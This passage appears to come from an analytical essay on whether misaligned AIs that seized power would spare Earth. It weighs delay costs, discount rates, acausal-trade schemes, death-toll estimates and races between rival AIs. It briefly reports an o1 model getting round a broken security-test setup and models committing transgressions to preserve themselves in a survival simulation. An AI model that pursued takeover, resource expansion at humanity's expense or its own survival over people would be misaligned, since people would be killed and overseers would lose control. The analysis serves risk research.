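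Rockets would also add some heat, as Zhu and Zhu point out, but the heat budget allows many launches. Lifting a kilogram completely out of Earth's gravity takes about 63 million joules. Even if rockets wasted nine-tenths of their energy, an AI could launch about 85 billion tonnes a year for 1 K of warming. Cooling is a harder problem, because machines in space would need very large radiators. If that permanently slowed the growth of space industry, the delay could exceed 3.6 doubling times.

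How much growth the AI gives up also depends on the limit it chooses. If it stopped at 1 K of warming instead of 10 K, it would give up seven doublings, or seven years at the annual pace. It would also give up more if its machines could tolerate more heat. By the same equation, a surface at 1,000 K, hot enough to melt aluminium, would allow about ten doublings beyond the 10 K level.

### What a patient AI would lose

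For an AI that wants as many galaxies as possible, delay has a cost because space is expanding and carrying distant galaxies out of reach. Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, calculates how fast this happens. Something leaving Earth now at the speed of light could eventually reach any galaxy that is currently within 16.5 billion light years. That radius shrinks by about one light year every year. A sphere's volume depends on the cube of its radius, so the fraction lost each year is

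3 × 1 ÷ 16,500,000,000 ≈ 1.8 × 10⁻¹⁰

or roughly one part in 5 billion. Ord puts the number of galaxies in this region at about 20 billion, of which about three slip out of reach each year.

Real probes would travel slower than light, so they would reach fewer galaxies. *What are the claims/arguments made in Eternity in Six Hours?* gives Armstrong and Sandberg's figures as 4 billion galaxies for probes at 99% of the speed of light, 762 million at 80% and 116 million at 50%. But Ord finds that the proportion lost to delay is almost the same at any speed above 2% of the speed of light. A comment on *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, an essay that also uses the 4 billion figure, puts the loss at one galaxy every few years, or about 10⁻¹⁰ of the total per year. That is about half Ord's rate, but the difference hardly matters here.

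At Ord's rate, an AI would have to wait about five years to lose a billionth of what it could reach:

| Length of delay | Where the figure comes from | Share of reachable galaxies lost | Loss to an AI that discounts at 5% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | Christiano's and Greenblatt's guesses | 2 × 10⁻¹¹ | 0.4% |
| 3 months | 3.6 doublings, accelerating growth | 5 × 10⁻¹¹ | 1.2% |
| 1 year | Greenblatt's "very likely" upper limit | 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 5% |
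| 3.6 years | 3.6 doublings, one a year | 7 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 16% |
| 7.2 years | 3.6 doublings, one every two years | 1.4 × 10⁻⁹ | 30% |

So Greenblatt's estimate that an AI would give up less than a billionth of its resources to preserve Earth doesn't depend on his guess about the month. It holds even if industry doubles only once a year and the AI loses the full 3.6 years. At the same growth rate, an AI with very heat-resistant machines would lose ten doublings and give up about two billionths.

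The numbers depend on the standard cosmological model, in which the expansion of space keeps accelerating. Ord warns that the limits might not apply if this is wrong. Delay also wastes the light of stars the AI hasn't reached yet, but stars typically shine for billions of years, so a year's delay wastes a similarly tiny share of it.

A patient AI might choose to wait for its own reasons. Ord points out that a year's delay is worthwhile if it makes spacecraft faster by one part in 5 billion, or improves the chance of success by as much. Bostrom (2003) similarly argues that, for humanity, cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years. If an AI spent a few months checking its probe designs before launch, it could move industry off Earth during the same months, so sparing Earth might add no delay.

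### What an impatient AI would lose

Bostrom's argument applies to anyone who values the distant future as much as the present, or nearly as much. An AI that discounts the future values a result less the longer it has to wait for it. At a discount rate of 5% a year, something worth 100 now is worth about 95 if it arrives a year later. If the AI's whole programme slips by a month, the programme loses

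1 − 1.05^(−1/12) ≈ 0.004

or 0.4% of its value. That is more than 200 million times what the same month costs a patient AI. The last column of the table shows how quickly the cost grows with longer delays.

Even a very small discount rate matters, because a month's delay reduces the value of what is delayed by less than a billionth only if the rate is below about 0.0000012% a year. Greenblatt excludes AIs for which a month's delay reduces that value by much more than one part in a million, equivalent to a rate of about 0.001% a year. An AI with that rate would still be extraordinarily patient by human standards, since it would give something a thousand years away about 99% of the weight it gives the same thing today.

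An AI with a 5% discount rate would hardly care about other galaxies, because anything a thousand years away would be worth almost nothing to it. It would mainly want to use Earth and the rest of the solar system as soon as possible. The enormous number of reachable galaxies, which makes Earth a tiny share of what a patient AI could use, would then be irrelevant. Christiano lists high discount rates among the reasons an AI might kill people, and a commenter on *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* makes the same point about an AI that cares slightly about humanity's long-term survival but wants to finish its immediate goals first.

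The essay replies that the option requiring the fewest resources for an AI in a hurry might be to digitise everyone and bring them back later, when it is more convenient. An AI willing to devote even less to humans could keep only genetic data and cultural records and restart humanity from those, though the essay accepts that this would kill everyone now alive. Either way, the AI could expand on Earth without waiting, so this kind of caring would not protect the planet.

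Greenblatt thinks impatience also makes a takeover less likely. An impatient AI gains less from power it can use only after a long struggle, and it has more reason to accept a deal that benefits it immediately. This argument is reasonable for AIs that would need years to take over, but weaker for one that could do so in weeks, and impatience doesn't protect people if an impatient AI has already won. A patient AI could also be in nearly as much of a hurry if it had rivals that wouldn't wait.

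## How much an AI would have to care

A patient AI with no rivals could probably spare Earth by giving up less than a billionth of the resources it could reach. It would gain very little by taking the planet (R), but it would still need some reason to value leaving it alone (V).

### Why a low price is not enough

Yudkowsky's comparison of Earth's sunlight with $77 of Bernard Arnault's fortune is about an AI whose V is zero. In the MIRI essay, he adds that random generosity wouldn't help. Arnault could make about 2.2 billion gifts of $77, but there are far more things than that he could spend $77 on, so any particular one would almost certainly get nothing.

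Selling Arnault something, such as an Oreo cookie, wouldn't work either. He might value the cookie at more than $77, but he can buy one for much less in a shop. An AI would likewise have no reason to give people Earth's sunlight in exchange for goods that its own machines could make using less of it.

Yudkowsky and Soares make the same point on their book's website, If Anyone Builds It. Keeping a pile of forty-one stones in your house would cost almost nothing, but you almost certainly don't do it. Most people don't put out sugar for the nearest anthill either.

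In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares discusses why people keep some animals. The number of horses fell sharply after the automobile arrived, and the rest remain because some people enjoy having them around. Cows are still numerous because nobody can yet turn their matter into something more useful than a cow. Soares thinks their numbers might collapse too if laboratories learn to grow meat. On this view, usefulness protects animals only until a better substitute appears, and after that they survive only if people like them.

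The argument also requires the AI to have a use for a little more energy. If it were content with a few gigawatts, R would be zero and it could leave Earth alone. Yudkowsky replies that a developer whose AI escaped to the woods with one solar panel would consider it a failure and build another AI. He also thinks that training on hard problems produces persistence. In a 2024 security test, the software that OpenAI's o1 model was supposed to break into had failed to start. The model found a way to start the software itself and make it output the secret text. But o1 was persisting at an assigned task, which is different from wanting a star's entire output. Still, one expansionist AI might be enough, since Greenblatt expects that if only some of the AIs in power wanted rapid industrial growth, it would happen unless the others stopped them.

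The Arnault comparison refutes only the claim that the solar system's size alone would protect people. It doesn't show whether an AI would want them alive. As Yudkowsky himself says, Arnault could easily spend $77 on something he wanted.

Soares likewise limits his post to an AI that is truly indifferent. He also thinks, though he doesn't defend the view there in any depth, that making an AI care even a tiny bit is almost as hard as making it do everything its developers want, if the caring has to survive the AI becoming superintelligent and reflecting on its goals.

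### Christiano's reply

Christiano thinks complete indifference is the wrong case to focus on, because even a very weak preference for or against human survival would outweigh a gain of a billionth to a trillionth of the AI's resources.

Humanity cares about many things enough to spend more than a trillionth of its income on them. That income is roughly $100 trillion a year, so a trillionth is $100. Christiano says most societies would spend much more than $100 a year on preserving the environment, treating fictional characters well, or respecting gods that hardly anyone believes in. A billionth would be $100,000, which is also less than humanity spends on many minor causes.

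He expects an AI's preferences to form messily, with many ways for it to end up caring slightly about the civilisation that created it. He knows of no plausible account of AI psychology that would justify confidence that it wouldn't care at all. He finds it plausible that the chance of it caring slightly is as low as 50%, but not 10%.

In a longer exchange with Soares, Christiano points out that evolution wasn't aimed at producing kindness towards weaker species, yet he thinks people would collectively give well over a millionth of their resources to protect what such creatures want. AI companies train their models on human writing and reward them for appearing kind, which seems at least as likely as evolution to produce some kindness. Yudkowsky replies that human kindness came from a long list of accidents, such as living in small groups that traded favours, and that AI training won't repeat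 them. One species can't show how common kindness is among intelligent minds, but the human example makes it hard to be 99% confident that AIs will have less than a millionth as much kindness as people do.

The researcher Carl Shulman agrees with Christiano's comment "approximately in full". Soares worries that surviving humans might build a rival superintelligence. Shulman replies that an AI could assign several superintelligent police to every person, and that running them would take little energy compared with the food people eat.

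Christiano thinks an AI takeover has about a 50% chance of killing billions of people, mostly because of fighting between AIs, violence during the takeover, or AIs with preferences that conflict with human survival. He considers all of these more likely than an AI that kills people incidentally because it doesn't care about them at all.

### A fixed share or a place in the ranking

"Caring slightly" can describe two very different kinds of AI. Greenblatt means an AI that would spend a tiny but fixed share of whatever it has on keeping humans alive. A commenter on his Redwood Research notes objects that the phrase more naturally describes an AI that ranks humans below other things.

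The commenter imagines valuing a peach at $5 and an apple at 5 cents. Suppose both fruits cost the same and a shopper with these preferences can afford 100 pieces. A hundred peaches are worth $500 to the shopper, while 99 peaches and one apple are worth $495.05. The shopper values an apple a hundredth as much as a peach, but would spend nothing on apples rather than 1% of the budget. A budget for 100 billion pieces of fruit wouldn't change that, unless the shopper got tired of peaches.

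The same reasoning applies to galaxies. Let N be the number of galaxies an AI could reach, c the number it would lose by sparing Earth, and v the value it places on a living Earth, measured in galaxies. If each additional galaxy is worth as much to it as the last, it spares Earth only when

v > c

An AI that gives up to a fixed share f of its resources spares Earth when

f > c/N

A month's delay costs an AI about 1.5 × 10⁻¹¹ of the galaxies it could reach, at the rate at which Ord finds them slipping away. The table compares an AI that would spend a billionth of its resources on Earth with one that values Earth at a hundredth of a galaxy:

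| Galaxies within reach | Galaxies lost in a month's delay | AI that gives a billionth | AI that values Earth at 0.01 galaxies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 116 million (probes at half the speed of light) | 0.002 | Would give up to 0.1, so spares Earth | Spares Earth |
| 4 billion (probes at 99% of the speed of light) | 0.06 | Would give up to 4, so spares Earth | Takes Earth |
| 20 billion (limit at the speed of light) | 0.3 | Would give up to 20, so spares Earth | Takes Earth |

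The ranking AI spares Earth only when slow probes leave it with comparatively few resources. It would give up a hundredth of a galaxy, or about a billion stars, to spare Earth, which isn't heartless by ordinary standards. But in the last row, a delay of only about one day would lose it that much.

Another commenter reaches a similar conclusion by considering how much matter people use. Suppose keeping someone comfortable takes 100 times their body weight in matter, or about 8,000 kilograms. The commenter estimates that a computer made from that much matter, running near the physical limits of computing, could do more in one second than all of today's computers could do in 3 billion years. An AI that valued computation for its own sake would have to like people enormously to keep them as they are.

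Most of this sacrifice comes early. Greenblatt estimates that giving humans a whole star in the long run would take far less than 10⁻²⁰ of a patient AI's resources. Even the ranking AI in the table would willingly give up that much, provided people survived the early period of rapid industrial growth. Greenblatt thinks an AI could build shelters and move everyone into them with probably less than a month's delay, but a month is still too long for an AI willing to wait only a day.

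One way to get a fixed share is through diminishing returns. Suppose an AI's satisfaction from N galaxies grows as the logarithm, ln N, so that each doubling adds the same amount. Losing c of them then costs it

ln N − ln(N − c) ≈ c/N

and a living Earth needs to add only slightly more satisfaction than that. The commenter who proposed the fruit example thinks Greenblatt is quietly assuming something like this.

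Greenblatt denies this. He calls the fruit example a "slight preference" and says he means a willingness to make small sacrifices in the decisions the AI actually faces. He suggests that even fairly utilitarian people probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain another galaxy, or kill aliens for their planet when leaving them alone required so little sacrifice. He concedes that an AI that cared only about the final arrangement of matter would have no reason to favour the humans who happened to be using some of it.

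In the same discussion, a critic calls it "absolutely bonkers" to expect a superintelligence to share the human habit of ignoring scale, because that habit would make it worse at many other things. This is a good objection to an AI that is careless about large numbers in general, but a weaker one to an AI that reasons well about scale and still won't kill existing people for a tiny relative gain. Such a restriction would affect very few of the AI's decisions, and it would lose almost nothing by keeping it, so there would be little pressure to drop it. Greenblatt's kind of caring is therefore coherent, and people show something like it, but he offers much less evidence that an AI would acquire it.

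### Other plans for Earth

If a preference worth a billionth of an AI's resources can decide what happens to Earth, other weak preferences could compete with the one for leaving it alone. The commenter with the fruit example suggests that an AI might slightly want to make Earth's economy grow, save its ecosystem, maximise obedience to the law, or create as much rewarding work as possible for a personal assistant. Any of these could kill everyone if pursued far enough.

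An AI could also have too many small preferences to satisfy them all. If it divided its resources equally among a trillion things it cared about, each would get 10⁻¹² of them. That is about a fifteenth of what the AI would lose from a month's delay, so humans would lose Earth even though the AI gave them their full share.

Greenblatt replies that an AI with other plans for the planet could still keep people alive elsewhere using few resources. He also thinks an AI is unlikely to keep a goal as specific as doing something strange to the people now alive. He gives active motives of this kind an 8% chance of causing many deaths and a 4% chance of causing extinction.

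Yudkowsky and Soares think even a preference for humans would probably go wrong. In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they suppose that an AI spends a millionth or a billionth of the universe on "free people getting what they want". It might grant every wish until somebody wished for humanity's destruction. It might hold people forever to the values of the 2020s, or count nearly all animals as people and build a paradise for nematodes, the most numerous animals.

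They also argue that an AI's preferences would interfere with each other. People who want to preserve nature might still remove parasites that eat other animals alive, if they could. An AI that wanted to preserve humanity could similarly want to change it. Soares doesn't count it as survival if the AI replaces people with an improved imitation, and a commenter on Greenblatt's notes compares this to giving a plush toy to someone who wants a pet.

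Christiano and Greenblatt answer that ordinary kindness involves asking those being helped what they want. People trying to help a weaker species that could talk would notice if it regarded the help as murder, and would try something else. This seems right about most people, but Dawes and Welsh knew that many Sioux objected to the break-up of their reservation and supported it anyway. After the exchange with Christiano, Soares said he was somewhat more inclined to think that a misaligned AI might keep humans and warp them to suit its preferences instead of killing them. Both sides therefore give some weight to an outcome in which people survive in a form they would hate.

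### What tests of language models show

Researchers have begun to measure what current models prefer, usually by forced choice. For example, *Incoherent Values?* (2026) gives a model two observations about the state of the world and asks which implied world it would prefer. Researchers can calculate a utility for each outcome from many such answers.

*Utility Engineering* (2025), by Mazeika and colleagues, applied this to different numbers of human lives and fitted logarithmic curves to the results. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, valued lives in the United States well below lives in China, and lives in China below lives in Pakistan. It gave weight to human lives, but in proportions that OpenAI presumably never intended.

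A logarithmic curve would be worrying in a powerful AI even without that bias. On such a curve, going from 8,000 living people to 8 million adds as much utility as going from 8 million to 8 billion. An AI with these values might keep one person in a thousand alive and have little reason to spend resources on the rest.

Today's models show something like the insensitivity to scale that Greenblatt's critic finds implausible in a superintelligence. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) asked models how good or bad it would feel to win or lose sums between 20 pence and £12. In nine models that had been through the later stages of training, the rating grew in proportion to the amount raised to a power between 0.01 and 0.37. Even at 0.37, a sum ten times as large gets a rating only 2.3 times as strong. The models rated small sums one at a time, so these ratings are weak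 evidence of how an AI would trade galaxies against people.

*AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) also gives some support to Christiano's view that preferences form messily. It ran forced-choice experiments on 20 models from ten providers and found that the models share similar preferences among questions and occupational tasks. Many of these preferences are hard to explain by what the developers were training for. This makes stray preferences more plausible, including the harmful ones that worry Yudkowsky and Soares.

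Preferences in these tests don't reliably carry over into behaviour. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) told models that succeeding at a task would produce a particular result, such as saving 1,000 people from a terminal illness. It reports a gap between how much models' choices suggest they value such outcomes and how they act when those outcomes are at stake. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) compared models' preferences in five deployment contexts, over outcomes that included human deaths averted, AI self-preservation and AI power, and reports that the preferences change with context. *Will AI Tell Lies to Save Sick Children?* (2025) found that models rank their values differently when an action affects a human instead of another AI, although more capable models were more consistent.

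Another approach is to put human welfare in conflict with the model's own survival, as a simulation in *Survival at Any Cost?* (2025) does. In the baseline runs, Gemini 2.0 Flash averaged about 25 transgressions, DeepSeek-R1-70B averaged 18, and Claude 3.5 Haiku averaged 0.3. These differences are too large to generalize about how much "AI" cares. But Claude 3.5 Haiku's restraint evidently wasn't fatal, since it survived every baseline run.

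A forced choice shows which of two outcomes a model ranks higher, but not whether it would give people a fixed share of its resources, which Greenblatt's argument depends on. To find out, researchers would have to give an AI a large budget with many possible uses and see whether any of it went to people. Even then, a share of a billionth would be practically impossible to detect.

A model's quick answers may also overstate how much it cares. Suppose a model chooses to preserve Earth one time in 100 when asked once. If preserving Earth takes ten steps, and the model reconsiders at each step with the same odds, it will finish once in 10²⁰ attempts. Real decisions aren't independent like this, but the commenter who raised the problem is right that a weak preference is easier to express in one answer than to act on through a long plan. The tests are evidence against the idea that training on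 human text leaves a model with no preferences about people. They can't show whether a model that had seized power would keep those preferences.

### Rewards from elsewhere

An AI that didn't care about people at all might still spare them if someone else paid it to, such as aliens it expected to meet later. Soares considers it plausible that an AI would store people's brain patterns and sell them to such aliens, but he thinks people rarely mean this when they ask why an AI wouldn't leave them alone.

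Someone the AI never meets could also reward it for sparing humans. In what its proponents call acausal trade, two parties that can't communicate each act on a prediction of what the other would do. David Matolcsi's *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* (2024) proposes such a trade. Suppose that a human civilisation somewhere builds a superintelligence that does what people want. The civilisation then runs many convincing simulations of societies about to create AI. If a misaligned AI takes over inside a simulation and commits itself to leaving the humans alone, the civilisation gives it ten real planets. If it harms them, it can expect at most a server to run on.

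An AI that had just taken over the real Earth couldn't tell that it wasn't in one of these simulations. If it thinks the probability that it is in one is p, and sparing Earth costs it one planet, restraint pays when

10p > 1 − p

which means that p must be more than one eleventh, or about 9%.

One planet is much too small a reward for a patient AI, because it could lose 0.3 galaxies from a month's delay. To keep the same threshold, the simulators would have to offer 3 galaxies. If they had 20 billion galaxies, a billionth of them would cover about six such rewards. The scheme could still work, but the simulators would have to commit more than Matolcsi's planets.

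Matolcsi quotes and answers several objections from Soares. One is that the payers might be extremely rare. Soares imagines them as other branches of a quantum multiverse in which humanity did better, and supposes that doing better would have taken 75 lucky coin flips. Such branches would have a weight of 2⁻⁷⁵, or about 3 × 10⁻²³. If the payers owned twenty billion galaxies, which contain around 2 × 10²¹ stars, everything they owned would be worth about a twentieth of a star to the AI. Matolcsi replies that the odds should be calculated from 200 years ago, when much more about humanity's future was still open.

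Soares also doubts that the survivors would know what to offer, since an AI might want paperclips, giant gold obelisks or anything else. Matolcsi thinks the simulated AIs needn't match the real one, as long as no AI can tell whether it is real or simulated. Finally, Soares objects that the survivors might prefer to spend the resources on themselves. Matolcsi says he would use some of his own share, and that only a few people would need to do the same.

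The outcome also depends on what the payers want. Matolcsi would give ten planets for leaving people alone on Earth but two for keeping them only as uploads. A commenter on Greenblatt's notes suggests other bidders might prefer a frozen copy of humanity or a pleasant zoo. Greenblatt would be surprised if the highest bidder wanted something people consider as bad as death.

All of this requires an AI to change its behaviour because of beings that nobody has observed, and to do so before its industry has made Earth unlivable. Greenblatt nevertheless guesses that outside rewards, the part of the argument with the least evidence, account for about 60% of the case for a small motivation, and the AI's own kindness for 40%.

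### Estimates of how many people would die

In his 2025 notes, Greenblatt uses these considerations to estimate probabilities, all of which assume that misaligned AIs have taken over. The estimates are his personal judgements, and he describes the notes as "pretty low-effort".

He puts the chance of at least a small motivation to keep humans alive at about 85%. He then allows a 20% chance that this motivation isn't enough, because the AI is impatient, can't coordinate with rivals, or never acts on it. Multiplying 0.85 by 0.8 gives 68%, which he rounds to 70%. He also sees a 30% chance of a large motivation, worth more than a thousandth of the AI's resources, which would overcome most of those obstacles. The chance of a large motivation and the chance that the AIs don't want rapid growth raise the figure to about 75%, leaving a 25% chance that industrial expansion kills a large fraction of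 humanity.

| Cause of death | Chance of extinction | Wider toll |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 15% | 25% chance that a high fraction of people die |
| AIs that actively want to kill or transform people | 4% | 8% chance of many deaths |
| The takeover itself, if industry doesn't cause extinction | 5% | About 25% of people die on average |
| All causes | About 25% | About 50% of people die on average |

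If the three extinction risks are independent, the chance that at least one causes extinction is 1 − 0.85 × 0.96 × 0.95, or about 22%, close to his rounded 25%. In the other 75% of cases, he expects about 35% of people to die, so the expected death toll is 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.35, or about half of humanity.

The result depends heavily on the 85% chance assigned to a small motivation. If that chance were 10% and the failure rate stayed at 20%, the chance that such a motivation protects people from industrial expansion would be only 8% (0.1 × 0.8). Most of the disagreement with Yudkowsky and Soares is about how likely the motivation is, and nobody has a good way to measure that.

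Greenblatt has since become a little more pessimistic. In a later comment, he gives a 35% chance that AIs would care enough by themselves to spend more than a ten-billionth of their resources on keeping humans alive. He gives a 75% chance that outside rewards would be enough, provided that the AIs care about such trades and nobody offers more for a different outcome. If the two were independent, there would be an 84% chance that at least one holds, almost exactly his original figure. But he agrees that they are correlated, which lowers the combined chance, and the conditions on the 75% lower it further. He now thinks there is perhaps a 35% chance that industrial expansion kills more than half of humanity, and about a 25% chance of something that is effectively extinction.

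Commenting earlier on Soares's post, he first gave a 50% chance that a takeover would kill more than 99% of people, and later lowered this to about 20%. Changes this large, without decisive new evidence, suggest that every figure here is a rough guess.

Levin expects about 89% of people to die if there is a takeover. He thinks Greenblatt gives too much weight to outcomes in the middle. Including futures without a takeover, Levin's overall estimate has two peaks:

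| Outcome | Levin's probability |
|---|---|
| Superintelligence kills less than 1% of people | 63% |
| It kills between 1% and 99% | 8% |
| Extinction, or a tiny remnant in zoo-like conditions | 29% |

He compares this to airliner accidents. Most kill nobody, and about half of the fatal ones kill everyone on board, because few combinations of speed and angle kill only some of the passengers. Similarly, hospitals, armies and power grids might hold off a hostile AI for a while, but once they failed, very little would stop it from killing everybody.

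This argument is reasonable for a war, but it applies less well to an AI that has already won and is deciding what to do with the survivors, because a small motivation could still matter then. Levin also challenges the whole calculation. He says that when present-day AI systems defy people, they usually seem to have slipped into a hallucinating, psychotic or deliberately malicious persona. An AI like that might kill everyone even if doing so caused it great harm and sparing them would have lost it very few galaxies.

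## When competing AIs make a small cost large

An AI that waited a month for Earth's sake would lose about 1.5 × 10⁻¹¹ of the galaxies it could reach, provided no competitor used the month to get ahead of it. Christiano thinks one might, and he considers conflict between AIs the most likely reason for humanity to die after a takeover. In his comments on *But why would the AI kill us?*, he writes that AIs at war might have to industrialise as fast as possible, or seize what people own, to avoid losing.

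In his Redwood Research notes, Greenblatt adds that a small motivation to keep people alive would not be enough in an uncoordinated industrial race if doing so took a substantial fraction of any one AI's resources. A simple example shows how easily it could take that much.

### What a month costs in a race

Suppose two AIs each own half of the world's industry, and both halves double every year, roughly the pace Binder calculates for full automation. One AI stops growing for a month to spare Earth and then carries on as before. It now has 2^(−1/12), or 0.944, times as much industry as its rival, so its share of the total is

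0.944 ÷ (1 + 0.944) ≈ 48.6%

If it instead grows 5% more slowly for ten years, it doubles nine and a half times while its rival doubles ten times. It ends up with 0.707 times as much industry as its rival, and its share falls to about 41%.

| What the AI gives up | Its share against a rival that gives up nothing | Reachable galaxies lost if it has no rival |
|---|---|---|
| One month | 48.6% | 1.5 × 10⁻¹¹ |
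| 5% of its growth rate for ten years | 41.4% | 9 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| One year | 33.3% | 1.8 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| 3.6 years | 7.6% | 6.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ |

The month's delay reduces the AI's share of industry by 1.4 percentage points, or 2.9% of what it would otherwise have had. That is nearly two billion times what a single ruler would lose. If the two AIs later divided 20 billion galaxies in proportion to their industry, the slower one would get about 290 million fewer. The rival would get almost all of those galaxies, so very few would be wasted.

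An AI willing to give up a billionth of its resources would accept falling behind by only about a tenth of a second. Greenblatt counts a motivation as large if the AI would give up more than a thousandth of its resources for it, but even a thousandth would justify a delay of only about a day.

Faster growth helps a single ruler but not an AI in a race. Stopping at 10 K of warming sets an AI back by at most 3.6 doublings, which take 3.6 years at one doubling a year but only about three months if growth accelerates. A single ruler loses much less from the shorter delay. In a race, a rival that doubles 3.6 times in the meantime leaves the slower AI with about 8%, however long those doublings take.

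All of this assumes that the faster AI can claim whatever the slower one leaves. If each had a secure right to half of the Sun's light and half of the galaxies, the slower AI would reach its share a month later and lose about as little as a single ruler would.

### Why one AI's restraint might achieve little

The two AIs also share a planet. Suppose they are the same size when their waste heat has warmed Earth by 10 K, and one of them then stops growing. If both had kept doubling every year, the average surface temperature would have reached 100°C in 3.6 years. If only the other one keeps doubling, it takes about four and a half years. By stopping, the first AI gives up most of its share of future resources to give people about eleven more months.

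Binder describes a similar problem among governments. If one American state banned the robots, the factories would open in a neighboring state. If the United States gave up the technology and China didn't, China would soon have a much larger industrial base. Even if both agreed to stop, they would have to prevent every other country from importing or developing the machines, and Binder writes that "someone would say yes." Any country that did could become far richer within a few years. In an economy that doubles every year, a two-year head start means four times the production.

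Reinvesting less has the same effect as starting late. In *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder compares two countries that start at the same size and could each grow at a continuously compounded 80% a year if they reinvested everything. One does, and the other reinvests half. After two years, the first produces about twice as much as the second.

Binder is writing about human governments deciding whether to allow automation, and the comparison with AIs is imperfect. Those governments would have to resist the temptation to automate indefinitely. For AIs, a limit on industry on Earth would be hardest to keep during the early race, when Earth held most of the industry, and would matter less as they built more in space. But both limits are unstable because each side gains most by being the one that breaks the limit.

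### Selection for the fastest

A long enough race would also change which AIs remained in it. *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (Hanson, 1998) models this process for colonists spreading between the stars. It assumes that colonies want different things, make their own decisions, and can claim any empty star system they reach first. Enforcing a claim against ships that travel at a large fraction of the speed of light seems especially hard. After enough time, the colonists at the frontier are those who can sustain the highest average speed, whatever the first colonists were like.

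In his model, a colony grows for a while and then launches ships towards stars a distance x away. The time from the founding of one colony to the founding of the next is T, so the frontier moves at a speed of x/T. At the frontier, where empty stars are easy to find, each colony leaves on average

G = N/A

successors, where N is the number of ships it launches and A is the number it must launch for one to survive the trip. If G were above 1, some colonists could leave a little earlier with fewer ships, still replace themselves, and pull ahead of the rest. The frontier therefore settles at the highest speed at which G is 1. Each colony may launch a great many ships, but on average only one founds a new colony.

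That leaves nothing for other purposes. If a line of colonies used a hundredth of its resources for something else and launched 1% fewer ships, it would shrink by 1% in each generation, to about 37% of its original size after 100 generations. But a line that gave up only a billionth would take nearly 700 million generations to shrink by half, so selection would eliminate barely kind AIs much more slowly than generous ones.

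Hanson is also describing behaviour after many generations of selection, whereas the AIs would probably decide what happens to Earth within decades of a takeover, when selection would have had little time to work. But an AI that foresaw the race could adopt the winning strategy immediately, and Hanson identifies two cases in which that strategy is to launch no ships until local growth slows. This would be bad for Earth, because the AIs would spend the period of fastest growth nearby.

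Hanson also predicts that regions behind the frontier will contain large amounts of unused resources, because few colonists stay there and those who do are in a hurry to catch up. An inhabited planet could survive because the colonists passed it by, but this is unlikely to help Earth, where the expansion would start.

Selection might even favour restraint. Hanson quotes the astronomers Carl Sagan and William Newman, who argued that aggressive civilisations don't last long once they have apocalyptic weapons, which leaves the galaxy to peaceful ones. He thinks such arguments rely too much on astronomers' intuitions about society. Hanson (2008) later says that how our descendants treat their environment will depend on how strongly they coordinate during a crucial era.

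### How the race could end

If both AIs in the example pause for a month, each keeps its 50% share and loses only 1.5 × 10⁻¹¹ of it, the same fraction a single ruler would lose. A binding agreement to pause would therefore make the loss from sparing Earth tiny again, and it could work even if only one of the AIs cared about people. If each expected to get 10 billion galaxies, the indifferent AI would lose about 0.15 of a galaxy by joining the pause. If the other AI were willing to give up a billionth of its resources, it could offer up to ten galaxies in return.

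The hard part is making sure both sides keep to the agreement. An AI that cheated for one day would raise its share by only about 0.05 percentage points, so a limit could hold if each side noticed violations within days and responded. Industry large enough to heat a planet is hard to hide. Superintelligences might also have options that governments lack, such as inspecting each other's software or jointly building a system to enforce the limit. We don't know whether this would work between AIs that are good at deceiving each other. The AIs would also have to agree quickly, because if energy use doubled every year from today's level, warming would reach 10 K in only about ten years.

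The race could also end because one AI pulls decisively ahead, which is why Soares doubts that fights over resources would last long. One argument in Forethought's podcast episode *When will AI transform the physical world?* is that having twice a rival's GDP could mean a 30-year lead in technology, enough for military dominance. In the two-AI example, an AI with a one-year lead is already twice as big as its rival.

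An early victory would reduce what the winner loses by sparing Earth to what a single ruler would lose. But if a one-year lead is enough to win, an AI that paused for a year could lose everything it has, instead of the 17 percentage points in the table. Each side would then have even more reason to hurry until the race was over. After that, people would depend entirely on what the winner wanted, with no second AI to bargain for them.

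Competition for Earth should ease as industry in space grows. Letting Earth's surface reach 100°C, instead of limiting warming to 10 K, would let an AI use about 2 × 10¹⁷ more watts on Earth. Once two competing AIs each had a thousand times that much power in space, taking the extra power on Earth would raise one AI's share of their combined power only from 50% to about 50.02%. If space industry doubled every year, it would reach that size about ten years after it matched the extra power available on Earth.

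But "soon" depends on how much the AIs care. Even then, an AI that held back while its rival took Earth would fall behind by about one part in 2,000, which is far more than an AI willing to give up only a billionth would accept. The loss would fall to a billionth only when the two AIs together were using more than half of the Sun's output, which would take another 19 years or so. Without an agreement, the AIs would need much more than a small motivation to spare people for people to get through those decades.

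### Seven percent against less than a billionth

Reservations held 138 million acres in 1887, about 7% of the roughly 1.9 billion acres of land in the contiguous United States. Earth receives 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the Sun's output. The reservations' share was about 160 million times as large as Earth's, so based on shares alone, we would expect Earth to be far safer than the reservations were.

But the settlers who wanted reservation land had little reason to care what share of the country it was. A homestead of 160 acres was only about a twelve-millionth of the country's land, but it could provide a living for a family that had no land. Many such families put pressure on the government, as did railroads and speculators, for whom a particular valley or town site could be worth a fortune.

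The same thing could happen among AIs. If a billion of them shared the Sun's output equally, each would have about 3.8 × 10¹⁷ watts. Earth's sunlight would add less than a billionth to their combined supply, but it would add 45% to the supply of any one AI that took it all. Earth's safety would then depend on whether AI society restrained its individual members. The United States sometimes restrained settlers, but it also used its army to support them.

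### When someone else pays for the war

Anderson and McChesney's *Raid or Trade?* model helps explain why that army mattered. Settlers who fought for land alone or with a local militia risked their own lives and money. Once there was a standing army, taxpayers across the country paid for the fighting.

Suppose that taking a valley would bring settlers $3 million, and that the nation would spend $5 million on troops to take it (the cost K). A government that counted everyone's gains and losses equally would leave the valley alone. But if the settlers pay only 2% of federal taxes, their share of K is $100,000, and they come out $2.9 million ahead. Thomas Jefferson objected to this in 1792, when he wrote that a war to gratify a few intruders would cost other Americans "a thousand times their value in taxes".

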